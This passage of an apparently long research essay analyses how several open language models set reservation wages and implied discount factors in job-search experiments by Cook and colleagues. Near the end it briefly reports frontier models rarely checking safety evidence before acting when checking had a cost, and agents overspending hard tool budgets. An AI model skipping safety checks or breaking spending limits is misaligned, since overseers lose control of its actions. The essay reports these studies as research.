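Describing the replies as a single step also has a drawback, because it treats every slip below the threshold alike, whether the offer falls short by 1 or by 60. In the earlier example, accepting 170 cost the worker very little, while accepting 110 would be a serious mistake. For the money-dividing games, Cook and colleagues used a random-utility model, in which a chooser makes mistakes less often when they lose more money. A similar model for the job search would let the chance of acceptance rise smoothly with the wage, and researchers could use it to distinguish a careless language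 model from one that is nearly indifferent around its threshold. The single step is simpler, and it doesn't require the researcher to know β beforehand.

Where a threshold existed, the team tried to solve numerically for the β that would produce it. This could also fail, because no β fits a threshold that is too low or too high. In many of the failures, the threshold was below the benefit.

### Results by model

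Gemma 3 had a reservation wage nearly all the time under every wording. The two Mistral Small models did nearly as well, and so did plain Phi 4, which is little more than half their size. The Phi 4 reasoning variants did worse under some wordings, and OLMo 2's results varied greatly from one wording to another. Mistral v0.3 ranked last because it accepted almost any offer.

The sample sizes of two regressions help quantify this. One regression uses every threshold the team found, and the other uses every β they could compute. Gemma 3 had 1,080 thresholds and passed nearly every time, so the total number of experiments can't be far above 1,080. The last column divides the number of usable βs by 1,080, which gives an upper limit on the share of experiments with a usable β, assuming every model was given the same experiments.

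| Model | Parameters (billions) | Thresholds | Usable β | Share of thresholds with a β | Share of experiments with a β (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 27 | 1,080 | 874 | 81% | 81% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 24 | 1,030 | 736 | 71% | 68% |
| Phi 4 | 14 | 1,029 | 700 | 68% | 65% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 24 | 1,044 | 626 | 60% | 58% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 14 | 758 | 324 | 43% | 30% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 14 | 618 | 273 | 44% | 25% |
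| OLMo 2 | 13 | 226 | 186 | 82% | 17% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 7 | 134 | not estimated | – | – |

Across all eight models, Cook and colleagues found a threshold in at most 69% of cases and a usable β in at most 43%. They conclude that large models are rationalisable within McCall's framework and the smallest isn't at all. This ranks the models fairly but overstates how well the large ones fit the framework, because even Gemma 3, the best of them, chose thresholds that fit no β about one time in five.

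OLMo 2 is one of the least consistent models, with a threshold in only about a fifth of the experiments. It would look like the most rational if results were reported only as a share of its thresholds, rather than of all experiments, because 82% of its thresholds led to a β, the highest share in the table. It refused most offers, so the thresholds it did have were probably high and seldom fell below the benefit.

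Mistral v0.3's 134 thresholds look odd for a model that accepts nearly everything. A few refusals at the very bottom of the list may explain them, since these are enough to create a switch point, as in the last row of the invented replies. That would also explain why the team had no β to put in the second regression. Some of the 134 thresholds may also be due to chance, because the fitting procedure tries every possible switch point and keeps the best, so even random answers will sometimes look like a step.

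The link between size and consistency is weaker than it first appears. OLMo 2 and Phi 4 are almost the same size, yet Phi 4 produced more than four times as many thresholds. Plain Phi 4 also matched the Mistral Small models on thresholds, although it has 10 billion fewer parameters. The three Phi 4 versions all have 14 billion parameters, so the gaps between them must come from training or from the way each version answers. Eight models from four developers aren't enough to separate the effects of size from those of training.

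Cook and colleagues describe Mistral Small 3.2, an update of 3.1, as more stable and better at following instructions. It did very slightly better than 3.1 on the threshold test (1,044 against 1,030) but produced 110 fewer usable estimates on the β test. A bank whose "preference audit" checked only for a clean switch from no to yes would have approved the update, even though the newer version more often switched at a wage that makes no sense for the stated goal.

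### Why the reasoning models did worse

The two versions of Phi 4 that work through the problem before answering did worse than plain Phi 4, which answers at once. Phi 4 Reasoning had 26% fewer thresholds than the plain model and less than half as many usable βs, and Reasoning Plus did worse still. In the examples that Cook and colleagues plot, Reasoning Plus makes many errors where the plain model shows a nearly clean step.

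The team doesn't explain this. One possible reason is that each wage is presented as a separate question, so a reasoning model solves the problem afresh every time. For example, it might estimate a threshold of 150 when the offer is 160 and accept, then estimate 175 when the offer is 170 and decline. Each answer follows from its own estimate, but accepting 160 and declining 170 looks like an error. A model that answers at once, by comparing the offer with the average in the prompt, would be more consistent because it doesn't calculate a new threshold each time.

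If that is right, the test partly rewards having a fixed rule of thumb, and the reasoning variants' poor results would reflect unstable arithmetic rather than the lack of a goal. A researcher could check this by asking about the same wage in the same scenario fifty times and reading the model's reasoning each time. If the threshold it calculates varies between runs, the errors come from calculation. If the threshold stays at 150 while the final answers still vary, the errors come from somewhere else. The comparison covers only one family of fairly small models, so it doesn't show that reasoning in general makes models worse at searching.

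### A clean step can come from a rule of thumb

A model passes the threshold test if it usually rejects low wages and accepts high ones. A model following McCall's rule would pass, but so would one that accepts any wage above the average, a rule that doesn't depend on the unemployment benefit, the spread of offers or the chance of dying.

In scenarios where offers average 150 with a standard deviation of 30 and the daily chance of ending is 5%, a model that followed this simpler rule without error would always switch at exactly 150. With a benefit of 100, the reservation-wage equation gives it a β of 0.85. With a benefit of 140, the same threshold gives a β of 0.48, because turning down 150 now gives up only 10 a day instead of 50 and so takes much less patience. With a benefit of 170, no β fits, because the model gives up 170 a day for as little as 150. An economist would call the model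 fairly patient in the first scenario, impatient in the second and irrational in the third, although it behaves the same way in all three.

Scenarios with a benefit above the average offer are therefore useful because they can identify a model that uses only the average, which a scenario with a benefit of 100 can't do. Some of the thresholds that yielded no β may come from models doing roughly this, though the pass rates alone can't confirm it. Checking whether thresholds move correctly when the benefit changes is a better test than checking whether they exist.

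### What the filter does to the estimates

Every later estimate of β uses only the experiments that passed all these checks, and these aren't a random sample. Suppose a model gives no weight to the future, so it should switch at the benefit, 100. Suppose also that slight noise in the measured thresholds puts the switch at 90 in half of the experiments and at 110 in the other half. The experiments at 90 are excluded because no β fits them, while those at 110 give a β of 0.21. The model's average β is then 0.21 instead of 0.

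Conversely, the filter makes a fully patient model look less patient. If the model's threshold of 173 is estimated as 163 in half of the experiments and 183 in the other half, the filter discards the high estimates, and the low ones give a β of 0.95. The filter therefore pulls both extremes towards the middle. Many of the discarded thresholds in the real data were below the benefit, so the filter probably makes the models look more patient than they would with the failures included.

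The size of the distortion differs between models. Gemma 3 lost about a fifth of its thresholds at the β stage, while Reasoning Plus lost 56%. If all the lost thresholds were below the benefit, and a researcher counted each as a β of zero, the average β for Reasoning Plus would fall by 56%. This is a rough bound rather than a correction, because even a β of zero can't explain a threshold below the benefit. But a comparison between the two models still depends heavily on how the researcher treats the lost thresholds.

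High-benefit scenarios are also more likely to drop out. In the running example, with a benefit of 100, any threshold between 100 and 173 has a β. With a benefit of 170, the range is only 170 to about 192. An error of 15 in the measured threshold would often push it outside the second range but usually not the first. The average βs for two models may therefore come from rather different sets of scenarios. Cook and colleagues include the benefit and the other parameters in their regressions, which helps, but the regressions can only adjust for differences among the scenarios that remain. A comparison limited to scenarios in which every model had a usable β would be cleaner, but the sample would be much smaller.

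### Separate questions instead of a search

In this experiment, each conversation consists of one prompt with one job offer, which the model accepts or rejects. A model that rejects an offer of 140 doesn't go on to collect the benefit and receive another offer the next day, so no model ever searches for a job. The researchers construct the reservation wage afterwards from separate replies.

Asking about each wage separately is a sensible shortcut for McCall's basic model, because the right threshold is the same every day. It also gives the researchers a reply to every offer on the list. In a live search, a model that accepted an offer on the second day would never respond to the rest. Because each reply comes from a separate conversation, the model can't make its answers consistent by copying earlier ones.

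Asking about each offer separately leaves out how past refusals affect the next choice, which is the part of the problem that matters most when a model acts as an agent over time. An agent that has refused nine offers can see those refusals in its context when it considers the next one. It might lower its standards after a run of bad offers, or hold out because it has refused similar offers before. Neither is rational in McCall's model, since past offers carry no information about future ones. A model could have a consistent threshold across separate questions and still drift in a real sequence, and the experiment wouldn't detect it.

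### Two versions and no replication

The Kansas City Fed published the study in November 2025, and the Federal Reserve Board released a revised version in January 2026. The two abstracts describe the same tasks, but their conclusions differ. In November, Cook (2025) reported that responses in the job search "may not always be rationalizable" and that the models' preferences "may not perfectly align with typical human preferences". In January, Cook and colleagues called the job-search responses "less consistently rationalizable" than those in the money-dividing games and said that the models' preferences "often align with human behavioral norms". The revised abstract is somewhat firmer about the job search but more favourable in its general comparison with people. Neither abstract mentions a new experiment that would explain the change.

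The January version also isn't entirely consistent internally. Its introduction reports stable discounting under tightly controlled prompts, but its abstract describes the job-search preferences as more fragile. The pass rates fit the abstract better.

No one appears to have repeated the job-search test on the frontier models of 2026. This is a serious gap because all eight models in the study are small by current standards, and none of the largest closed models were included. The nearest later work uses other tasks. Buchanan and Foster estimated risk preferences from investment choices and got values that differed by nearly a factor of four between model families, so results from eight open models may not hold for others. They leave open whether such preferences persist when a model deliberates or faces a different economic task. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large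 Language Model (2026)* used a questionnaire about smaller sums now or larger sums later and found that Claude and Gemini discounted the future at about an eighth of the rate of people in a comparison group, but the questionnaire involved no search.

Running the old prompt on a frontier model might reveal little about the model's own patience. The model could solve the reservation-wage equation correctly, refuse every offer below 173 and pass every check. Its implied β would be 1, but only because it correctly followed the prompt's instruction to maximise lifetime income. To measure its patience, a researcher would probably have to remove that instruction and let the model decide how much later income should count.

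## How patient the models' choices make them look

Taken at face value, the discount factors that Cook and colleagues estimated imply very impatient workers. The average β for a given model and wording was mostly between about 0.2 and 0.8, and the standard deviation of the individual estimates was nearly always 0.2 to 0.3.

The team plots the averages without listing them, but adding two coefficients from one of its regressions gives each model's typical β in the job-search wording. This β is for a scenario with its numbers at their averages and a benefit no higher than the average offer. The last column below converts that β into a threshold for the baseline example.

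| Model | β | Value today of 100 due in a week | Threshold in the baseline example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.82 | 24 | 147 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.64 | 4.5 | 134 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 0.55 | 1.5 | 128 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.47 | 0.5 | 124 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 0.46 | 0.4 | 123 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.44 | 0.3 | 122 |
| Phi 4 | 0.20 | 0.001 | 110 |

The period in this prompt is a day, so a searcher with β = 0.8 values a dollar ten days away at about 11 cents, and one with β = 0.2 values a dollar two days away at 4 cents. Cook and colleagues note that these figures don't align well with the usual estimates for people. A β of 0.8 would be low but imaginable if the period were a year.

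The same range of β, from 0.2 to 0.8, looks much less extreme when converted to wages. In the baseline example, it puts the threshold between about 110 and 145, against an optimum of 173. A worker with a threshold of 110 accepts 91% of offers, one with a threshold of 145 accepts 57%, and the best policy accepts 22%. Before the first offer arrives, the best policy has an expected total income of about 3,535. A threshold of 145 lowers this by 5%, to 3,365, and a threshold of 110 lowers it by 12%, to 3,103. Taking the first offer, whatever it is, lowers it by only 15%. So a β of 0.2 suggests near-total disregard for next week but corresponds to a fairly modest loss of income, and that loss should matter more than β to someone deciding whether to let a model search on their behalf.

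### How stable the estimates are

Cook and colleagues say in their introduction that they document "stable discounting patterns". This is hard to accept, given how widely their estimates vary. A number drawn at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, has a standard deviation of 0.29. In the worst cases, a reader who knows the model and the wording can predict little more about a single estimate of β than that it lies between 0 and 1.

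Some of this spread probably comes from measurement, because the formula turns moderate differences in threshold wages into large differences in β. For a model with an average β of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, typical estimates run from 0.25 to 0.75, which correspond to thresholds of 112 and 141 in the baseline example. The coarse list of test wages adds further error. But the estimates also vary systematically with the scenario, which is a bigger problem for interpreting β as a preference, because a taste for early income shouldn't depend on the size of the unemployment benefit. In the regression, when the benefit exceeds the average offer, Gemma 3's β falls from 0.82 to 0.56 and Phi 4 Reasoning Plus's rises from 0.46 to 0.64, which reverses their order. Changing only the story moves OLMo 2's β by about half the scale.

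Cook wrote in the earlier abstract that the responses "in some cases suggest inconsistent preferences", which is closer to the evidence, but the average over many scenarios is steady. The gap between Gemma 3 and plain Phi 4 in the job-search wording is far too large to be chance, and there are at least four possible explanations for it.

### Learned impatience

Cook and colleagues suspected from the start that training chat models to satisfy users quickly would make them settle early. All seven models in the table look impatient, and other kinds of experiments have also found early settling. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 models a set of buttons with unknown average payouts and fifty presses to earn as much as they could. With ten buttons, the two larger models tried only about 65% of them even when they reasoned step by step,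 and hardly any new ones after the first ten presses. Without reasoning, all the models tried about 25%.

Models also used to look impatient when asked directly about delayed payments. In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) offered models sums of up to $1,000 with delays of one month to fifty years, and every model discounted later money more steeply than people do.

In the job-search experiment, each wage offer gets one prompt and one reply, so rejecting an offer ends the conversation as quickly as accepting it. A habit of finishing quickly would therefore not by itself lead a model to accept a low wage. The habit could explain such choices only if it carried over from the model's own conversations to the life of an imaginary worker. That may happen, but it is a bigger claim than saying that chat models answer quickly.

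More recent answers to questions about delay don't fit with general impatience either. On the questionnaire in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Claude and Gemini valued a dollar received in ten days at about 98 cents. With Gemma 3's β from the job search, it would be worth 13 cents. Claude and Gemini are chat models too, so if training for user satisfaction were enough to produce steep discounting, they should have shown it on the questionnaire.

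The same researchers then gave two small Qwen3 models a harder test, raising the later sum until the model switched to it, up to twenty times the immediate sum. When the 4-billion-parameter model answered directly, its median discount rate valued a dollar ten days away at 85 cents, but its most extreme answer valued it at 13 cents, the same as Gemma 3. When it wrote out its reasoning, it had a switching point on only 10 of 27 questions, down from 26 when it answered directly. In one case it chose $31 today over a guaranteed $620 in a week, after citing inflation as a reason to refuse a smaller later sum in the same comparison. These choices are very impatient, even without any instruction to maximise income, but they seem to reflect a stock phrase about "immediate access" more than a steady discount rate.

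The best way to test the suspicion would be to compare the same model before and after chat training. OLMo 2 suits this well because AllenAI publishes checkpoints, saved copies from different stages of training. If β falls at the stage where the developer trains on human ratings, learned impatience becomes much more plausible. Researchers should also reverse the question in some runs, so that "yes" means continuing to search. Otherwise a model that tends to say "yes" will accept too many offers and look impatient.

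### Miscalculation

A worker who follows the prompt and maximises lifetime income has β = 1. On this view, a model with a threshold of 110 has either ignored that goal or failed to work out what it requires, so the threshold is not evidence of how patient the model is. The second explanation is plausible for plain chat models that had to reply with a single word.

Ordinary slips can produce quite specific values of β. Suppose a worker compares today's offer with refusing it and then taking whatever comes tomorrow. In the baseline example, refusing seems to be worth 100 + 19 × 150 = 2,950, so the worker accepts anything above 2,950/20 = 147.5. This worker is perfectly patient and has merely overlooked that tomorrow's offer can also be refused. The inversion from threshold to discount factor nevertheless returns β = 0.82, which happens to be Gemma 3's value in the table. (It probably is a coincidence.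 The same slip would give a β of only 0.46 with a benefit of 140, and Gemma 3's β shows no such decline as the benefit rises towards the average offer.)

A model can solve a simple stopping problem correctly when it has the right information and can reason before acting. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) used a puzzle in which one of several boxes holds a prize. At each step, the model can either commit to a box or check one, which multiplies the eventual prize by a stated discount factor. The best policy is to commit once the most likely box's probability of holding the prize exceeds that factor. Given the probabilities, even Qwen3-8B, a small thinking model, could follow this policy. If it had been more impatient than the stated discount factor implied, it would have committed too soon. However, the puzzle is much easier than McCall's problem because the model only has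 to compare two numbers at each step.

Reasoning has similar effects in choices that involve no search. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested 20 models on risky choices and found that reasoning models came close to maximising expected payoffs, while conversational models fell well short. Comparisons between related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was a key factor. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023), GPT-4's estimated discount rate fell by roughly 30% when it reasoned step by step. The estimate therefore depends partly on how the model produces its answer and can't be read purely as a preference.

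The job-search results only partly fit this account. In the job-search wording, the two reasoning versions of Phi 4 have a β of 0.55 and 0.46, against 0.20 for the plain version, as expected if working through the problem brings β closer to 1. In the financial-asset wording the order reverses, with 0.58 for the plain version and 0.35 and 0.46 for the others. Random slips should also push thresholds above 173 about as often as below it. The estimation discards thresholds that are too high, so some upward errors would go unseen. But many of the failures that Cook and colleagues report were thresholds below the benefit, so if the models are miscalculating, they mostly set thresholds too low.

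The obvious test is to tell the model in the prompt that "the income-maximising cut-off is 173". If it still accepts 110, it has some reason for stopping early other than not knowing the cut-off. A switch to 173 is weaker evidence, because the model may just be following the number it was given. Even a refusal to switch needs careful interpretation, because Schmied and colleagues found that their models' written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but in 64% of those cases the models still took the greedy action.

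It would be more informative to let the model run code without telling it what to compute. The code would show whether the model used a β of 1, some other β or no discounting equation at all. A model that computes a reservation wage of 173 and then accepts an offer of 110 would be failing to act on what it knows. A model that enters β = 0.9 without being asked would be adding its own preference, or at least a number from a textbook.

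### Risk aversion and the chance of death

Refusing an offer is a gamble, so a fully patient worker who dislikes risk enough can stop at 145, as the earlier three-worker example showed. The prompt also mentions the worker's possible death twice, which might add to a model's caution. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) told a small Qwen3 model to adopt an emotion before it chose between a sure sum and a gamble, and it almost never gambled when the emotion was fear. Cook and colleagues tried to separate risk from patience by steering models' internal activations towards each concept, and saw no material difference between the effects.

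Risk aversion does not easily explain the thresholds at the lower end of the table. In the baseline example, a patient worker would set a threshold of 110 only with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of about 31. Such a worker would take a certain wage of 102 over a coin toss between wages of 100 and 200. Phi 4 seems unlikely to be that risk-averse in general. Tak and colleagues found almost no risk aversion in their Qwen3 model without an emotional prompt. With thinking on, the model switched from the sure sum to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value became higher.

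The models' response to the stated chance of death is stronger evidence against explaining their choices by a fear of death. In Cook and colleagues' regression on the thresholds, raising the chance of death by one standard deviation moved the threshold by only about 1, up or down, for six of the seven models in the table. OLMo 2's threshold rose by nearly 6, when it should have fallen. In the baseline example, raising the daily chance from 1% to 5% should lower the threshold of a patient, risk-averse worker from 166 to 145, and that of an income-maximiser from 194 to 173. The paper doesn't list the chances it used, so these falls can't be compared directly with the regression results, but a fear of death should still make the thresholds depend on how likely death is.

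The asset wording provides another check because it replaces the worker's death with a market collapse. If talk of dying made models cautious, β should be lower in the job-search wording. It is higher for four of the seven models, about the same for one and lower for two. The wordings also differ in other ways, so a cleaner experiment would change only the ending, from "you die" to "the programme closes", and keep every number fixed. The researcher could also run the coin-toss test of risk attitude.

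The weak response to the chance of death is also evidence against some forms of miscalculation. A model that set up the right problem but made arithmetic errors should still become less choosy, on average, as the chance of death rises. A truly impatient searcher would barely react, as would a model that never used that probability.

### A rule of thumb

The above-average rule described earlier gives a β of 0.85 in the baseline example, so it is slightly too choosy to match Gemma 3 and much too choosy to match the other models. An equally simple rule is to set the reservation wage halfway between the benefit and the average offer, at 125. That converts to a β of 0.49, in the middle of the table, even though a model following this rule does no discounting.

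Rules like these can be detected because they make the implied β fall as the benefit rises. Under the halfway rule, it drops from 0.49 to 0.27 when the benefit in the example goes from 100 to 140. For a searcher whose real β is 0.79, the implied β is 0.79 at both benefit levels. For a patient, risk-averse worker, it rises from 0.79 to 0.92, because a higher benefit makes waiting more comfortable. The regression on β can therefore help test whether a model follows such a rule, though Cook and colleagues didn't point this out. The table shows how much each model's β changes when the benefit or the average offer rises by one standard deviation.

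| Model | Higher benefit | Higher average offer |
|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 | −0.21 | +0.19 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | −0.12 | +0.11 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | −0.12 | +0.09 |
| OLMo 2 | −0.10 | +0.12 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.00 | +0.05 |
| Gemma 3 | +0.05 | −0.04 |

The first four models show the pattern that a rule of thumb predicts. OLMo 2's results point the same way, though its benefit figure is too uncertain to exclude zero. An unstated cost of refusing offers would also make β fall as the benefit rises, but a patient worker with such a cost would respond strongly to the chance of death, and these models don't. For the Phi 4 family in particular, β seems to be the wrong summary, because it reflects the values of the benefit and the average offer in each scenario at least as much as any weight on the future.

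Gemma 3's β, by contrast, hardly changes with either quantity as long as the benefit stays below the average offer. Its thresholds also rise by about 5 when the spread of offers increases by one standard deviation, as they should for a searcher who values the chance of a very good offer. The thresholds of the Mistral Small and Phi 4 models change by only about 1 or less. Gemma 3 is therefore the only model here whose choices impatience could plausibly explain, though a consistent error that keeps the right structure could also explain them. Neither explanation fits the drop in its β to 0.56 in the high-benefit scenarios very well.

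An experimenter can distinguish a rule from impatience by changing something the rule ignores. In the baseline example, doubling the spread of offers would raise an impatient worker's threshold from 145 to 160, but a rule of accepting any above-average offer would keep its threshold at 150. If the model writes out its reasoning, reading it would also help.

None of this would reveal a taste for early income while the prompt still dictates the goal. Removing the sentence about lifetime income would leave the objective open and let such a taste show in the model's choices, but those choices could also have other causes. Tak and colleagues found that thinking models maximise expected gains even without being told to, though their Qwen3 model's choices over time were much odder, since it required less compensation for longer delays. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*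 (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models chose later options when the prompt was oriented towards the future, so cues in an open prompt could steer the result. A model told "You are a worker" might also copy a discount rate that textbooks attribute to people, which in an open-objective experiment could be mistaken for the model's own preference. Copying can't easily explain the existing results, since even a textbook β of 0.95, wrongly applied to each day, gives a threshold of about 162, well above any in the table.

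## How models respond to benefits, search costs and minimum wages

If a model really discounts the future, a single discount factor should predict both the level of its threshold and how far the threshold moves when the benefit, the average offer or the chance of ending changes. For most of the models that Cook and colleagues tested, the level and the movements imply different discount factors.

### Benefits and average offers

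The reservation-wage equation is w* − b = [B/(1 − B)]·G, where B is the effective discount factor and G is the expected excess of the next offer over the threshold. Let F(w*) be the share of offers below the threshold. Raising the threshold by one unit lowers G by 1 − F(w*), because only the offers above the threshold lose anything. Differentiating both sides with respect to the benefit therefore gives

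dw*/db − 1 = −[B/(1 − B)]·(1 − F(w*))·dw*/db

and solving for the derivative gives

dw*/db = (1 − B)/(1 − B·F(w*))

In the baseline example, B is 0.95 and F(w*) is 0.777, so the derivative is 0.05/0.262, or 0.19. Raising the benefit by 10 should therefore raise the threshold by only about 2.

The same steps for the average offer, with the spread held fixed, give a weight of B(1 − F(w*))/(1 − B·F(w*)), which is 0.81. The weights on the benefit and the average offer add up to one for any degree of patience. This is because adding 10 to the benefit and to every offer raises the worker's income by 10 in every period, whatever the worker chooses, so the threshold rises by exactly 10.

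The 0.19 is also the share of days a worker can expect to spend on the benefit after refusing today's offer. Under the best policy, that is 3.8 days on average out of an expected 20, counting today, and the worker earns wages on the rest. A short-sighted searcher gives later days much less weight. With a β of 0.21 and a threshold of 110, all the later days together count for only about a quarter as much as today. A worker who refuses today's offer receives only the benefit today, so the weight on the benefit rises to 0.82.

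The table shows how far the threshold should move in the baseline example at three levels of patience, and how far it would move under the rule of thumb that sets it halfway between the benefit and the average offer.

| Change | β = 1 | β = 0.79 | β = 0.21 | Halfway rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit rises by 1 | +0.19 | +0.36 | +0.82 | +0.50 |
| Average offer rises by 1 | +0.81 | +0.64 | +0.18 | +0.50 |
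| Standard deviation of offers rises by 1 | +1.08 | +0.44 | +0.03 | 0 |
| Daily chance of ending rises from 1% to 10% | −32 | −6 | −1 | 0 |

Cook and colleagues regressed each model's thresholds on these four quantities. Gemma 3's threshold rises by 26 when the benefit rises by one standard deviation, and by 30 when the average offer does. Without the parameter values, we can't tell whether Gemma 3 gives nearly equal weight to equal sums of money, because one standard deviation of the benefit could be a much larger sum than one standard deviation of the average offer.

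The missing units can be estimated from the coefficients. A model's weight on the benefit or the average offer is its coefficient divided by the standard deviation of that variable. If the two weights add up to one, this gives an equation for each model with two unknown standard deviations, and each should be roughly the same for every model. With standard deviations of 62 for the benefit and 51 for the average offer, seven of the eight models satisfy the equation to within about 1%. That is a surprisingly good fit for such a crude method, but it would be just as good if all seven models overreacted to money amounts by the same proportion. Their relative weights would still be right in that case.

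The eighth model is Mistral v0.3, whose weights add up to only about 0.7. It had very few thresholds to begin with.

The last column of the next table gives the weight that each model's typical β in the job-search wording would imply in the baseline example.

| Model | Threshold change per standard deviation of benefit | Per standard deviation of average offer | Estimated weight on benefit | Weight implied by β |
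|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | +32.8 | +24.3 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | +29.2 | +26.6 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 | +26.1 | +29.5 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| OLMo 2 | +16.5 | +38.1 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| Phi 4 | +11.3 | +41.7 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | +4.2 | +47.2 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | +3.8 | +48.5 | 0.06 | 0.61 |

Gemma 3 and Mistral Small 3.1 set thresholds low enough to suggest impatience, and they respond to the benefit about as much as an impatient searcher should.

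No single discount factor fits plain Phi 4. Its thresholds are low enough to imply a β of 0.20, but it gives the benefit a weight of 0.18, almost exactly what a fully patient worker would give it in the baseline example. The two reasoning versions give the benefit even less weight than that, and a fully patient worker in the same example would still give it 0.12 if the daily chance of ending were only 1%. The three Phi 4 models seem to start from the average offer and largely ignore the benefit unless it is large. When the benefit exceeds the average offer, the threshold in all three jumps by a further 9 or 10.

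This comparison is rough because the regression pools all three wordings of the story and fits straight lines to a relationship that is curved in theory. It also includes thresholds below the benefit, which the estimates of β exclude. But these differences are too small to explain a gap between 0.18 and 0.82, which supports the earlier suspicion that β is the wrong summary for the Phi 4 family.

### Search costs

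A search cost of c a day works like a cut in the benefit from b to b − c, as in the hidden-cost example. In the baseline example, a cost of 20 a day lowers a patient worker's threshold from 173 to about 169. The equivalence is exact if the worker pays the cost on the day they refuse an offer. If they pay it when the next offer arrives, they discount it by B.

Search costs affect the threshold much more when the prize is a single payment. *BEACON* (2025), a method for deciding when to stop sampling answers from a language model, uses this version of the problem. As in McCall's first model, each draw costs a fixed amount c and the threshold r solves c = E[max(x − r, 0)], so raising the cost by 1 lowers the threshold by 1/(1 − F(r)). With the offers in the baseline example and a threshold of 173, the threshold falls by 4.5, compared with 0.19 for a permanent job. The effect is smaller for a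 permanent job because the worker receives the higher wage every day.

Experiments that test whether a model responds to costs at all should therefore probably start with one-off prizes. To study how the model would search for a job, an experimenter needs large daily costs or a list of very closely spaced wages.

*Competitive Information Disclosure with Heterogeneous Consumer Search* (2025) builds its model of shopping on the fact that reservation values always fall as search costs rise. This lets an economist infer a shopper's search cost from the value at which she stops. Making the same inference for a language model would require evidence that it responds to search costs in a regular way, but Cook and colleagues included no explicit search cost in any of their three wordings.

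The nearest evidence on recent models comes from a decision unrelated to job search. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) gave four models the chance to look at safety evidence before going ahead with an action. All four looked every time when looking was free. When it had a stated cost, Claude Opus 4.8 looked in 72% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 33%, while o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never looked.

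In the same experiment, the models also didn't seem to be simply weighing cost against gain. Some prompts added a duty to fix any problems the evidence revealed, which should make looking less attractive to anyone who wants to avoid costs. Yet when evidence was costly, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both looked more often if they had this duty (47% and 92%, respectively). The researchers suggest that the language of obligation may make looking seem like part of the procedure rather than a choice, though they can't confirm this from their experiment. If wording can offset a cost, the way a search cost is described could matter as much as its size.

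Agents that pay for tools show the opposite weakness. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), agents answered queries with tools that each had a price per call, under a hard limit on total spending. They often broke the limit, and telling them in the prompt what they had spent didn't reliably stop them. These agents bought too much, where the models in the safety test often bought nothing. Neither experiment varied the cost in small steps, so neither can provide a threshold to compare with the theory. (Tests in which a model pays to inspect boxes come closer, but they involve prizes and not wages.)

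### The chance of ending and the spread of offers

In the baseline example, a patient worker's threshold should fall from 194 to 162 as the daily chance of ending rises from 1% to 10%. The models' thresholds barely moved, as described in the discussion of fear of death.

That is what theory predicts for an extremely impatient model. Impatience can't explain Phi 4's behavior, however, because an extremely impatient model would also follow the benefit closely, and Phi 4 doesn't.

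With a β of 0.82, Gemma 3's threshold should fall from about 150 to 144 as the chance of ending rises from 1% to 10%. Suppose, for illustration, that Cook and colleagues used chances of 1%, 5% and 10% equally often. One standard deviation would be 3.7 percentage points, and Gemma 3's threshold should fall by about 3 for each standard deviation increase. A fully patient worker's threshold would fall by about 13. The estimated fall for Gemma 3 is 0.3, with a standard error of about 1. On these assumptions, the estimate rules out a fully patient worker who takes the chance of ending seriously, and it is hard to reconcile even with a β of 0.82. If the real chances covered a narrower range, the conflict with 0.82 would disappear.

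One reason for the weak response may be that a probability is harder to use than a wage. A model can compare an offer of 160 with an average of 150 directly, since both are daily amounts. To use a 5% daily chance that the job ends, it has to work out that the job will last about twenty days, then multiply that by the daily wage.

The spread of offers raises a similar problem. For a threshold held fixed, G rises by φ(z) for each extra unit of standard deviation, where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at the threshold. The threshold itself should then rise by

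dw*/dσ = B·φ(z)/(1 − B·F(w*))

For the patient worker this is 1.08, so a one-unit change in the spread of offers matters more than a one-unit change in the average offer. *BEACON* notes that a distribution with a heavier right tail justifies a higher threshold.

Only Gemma 3 (+5.2 per standard deviation) and OLMo 2 (+4.3) clearly respond this way. Gemma 3's coefficient would match a β of 0.82 if the spreads in the experiment had a standard deviation of about 11. On that assumption, Mistral Small 3.1's own β implies a coefficient of nearly 3, but the estimate is 0.7 with a standard error of 0.9. Mistral weights the benefit and the average offer sensibly but seems not to account for the value of a wider spread. The halfway rule would produce the same pattern.

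Mistral v0.3's threshold falls by 18 when the spread increases, which makes no economic sense. It also rises with the average offer and does not change with the benefit. The list of test wages may explain this pattern. If the researchers built each list around the average offer and widened it when the spread was larger, the bottom of the list would rise with the average and fall with the spread. A model that refused only the lowest few offers would then appear to have a threshold that follows the bottom of the list. The same problem could affect, less severely, any model whose threshold mostly follows the average. Using one fixed list of wages in every scenario would remove the problem.

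### What a minimum wage should do

The effect of a minimum wage on an optimal searcher depends on what happens to offers below it. Employers might raise them to the minimum, or withdraw them so that the worker gets no offer that day. Or the worker might get a different, legal offer.

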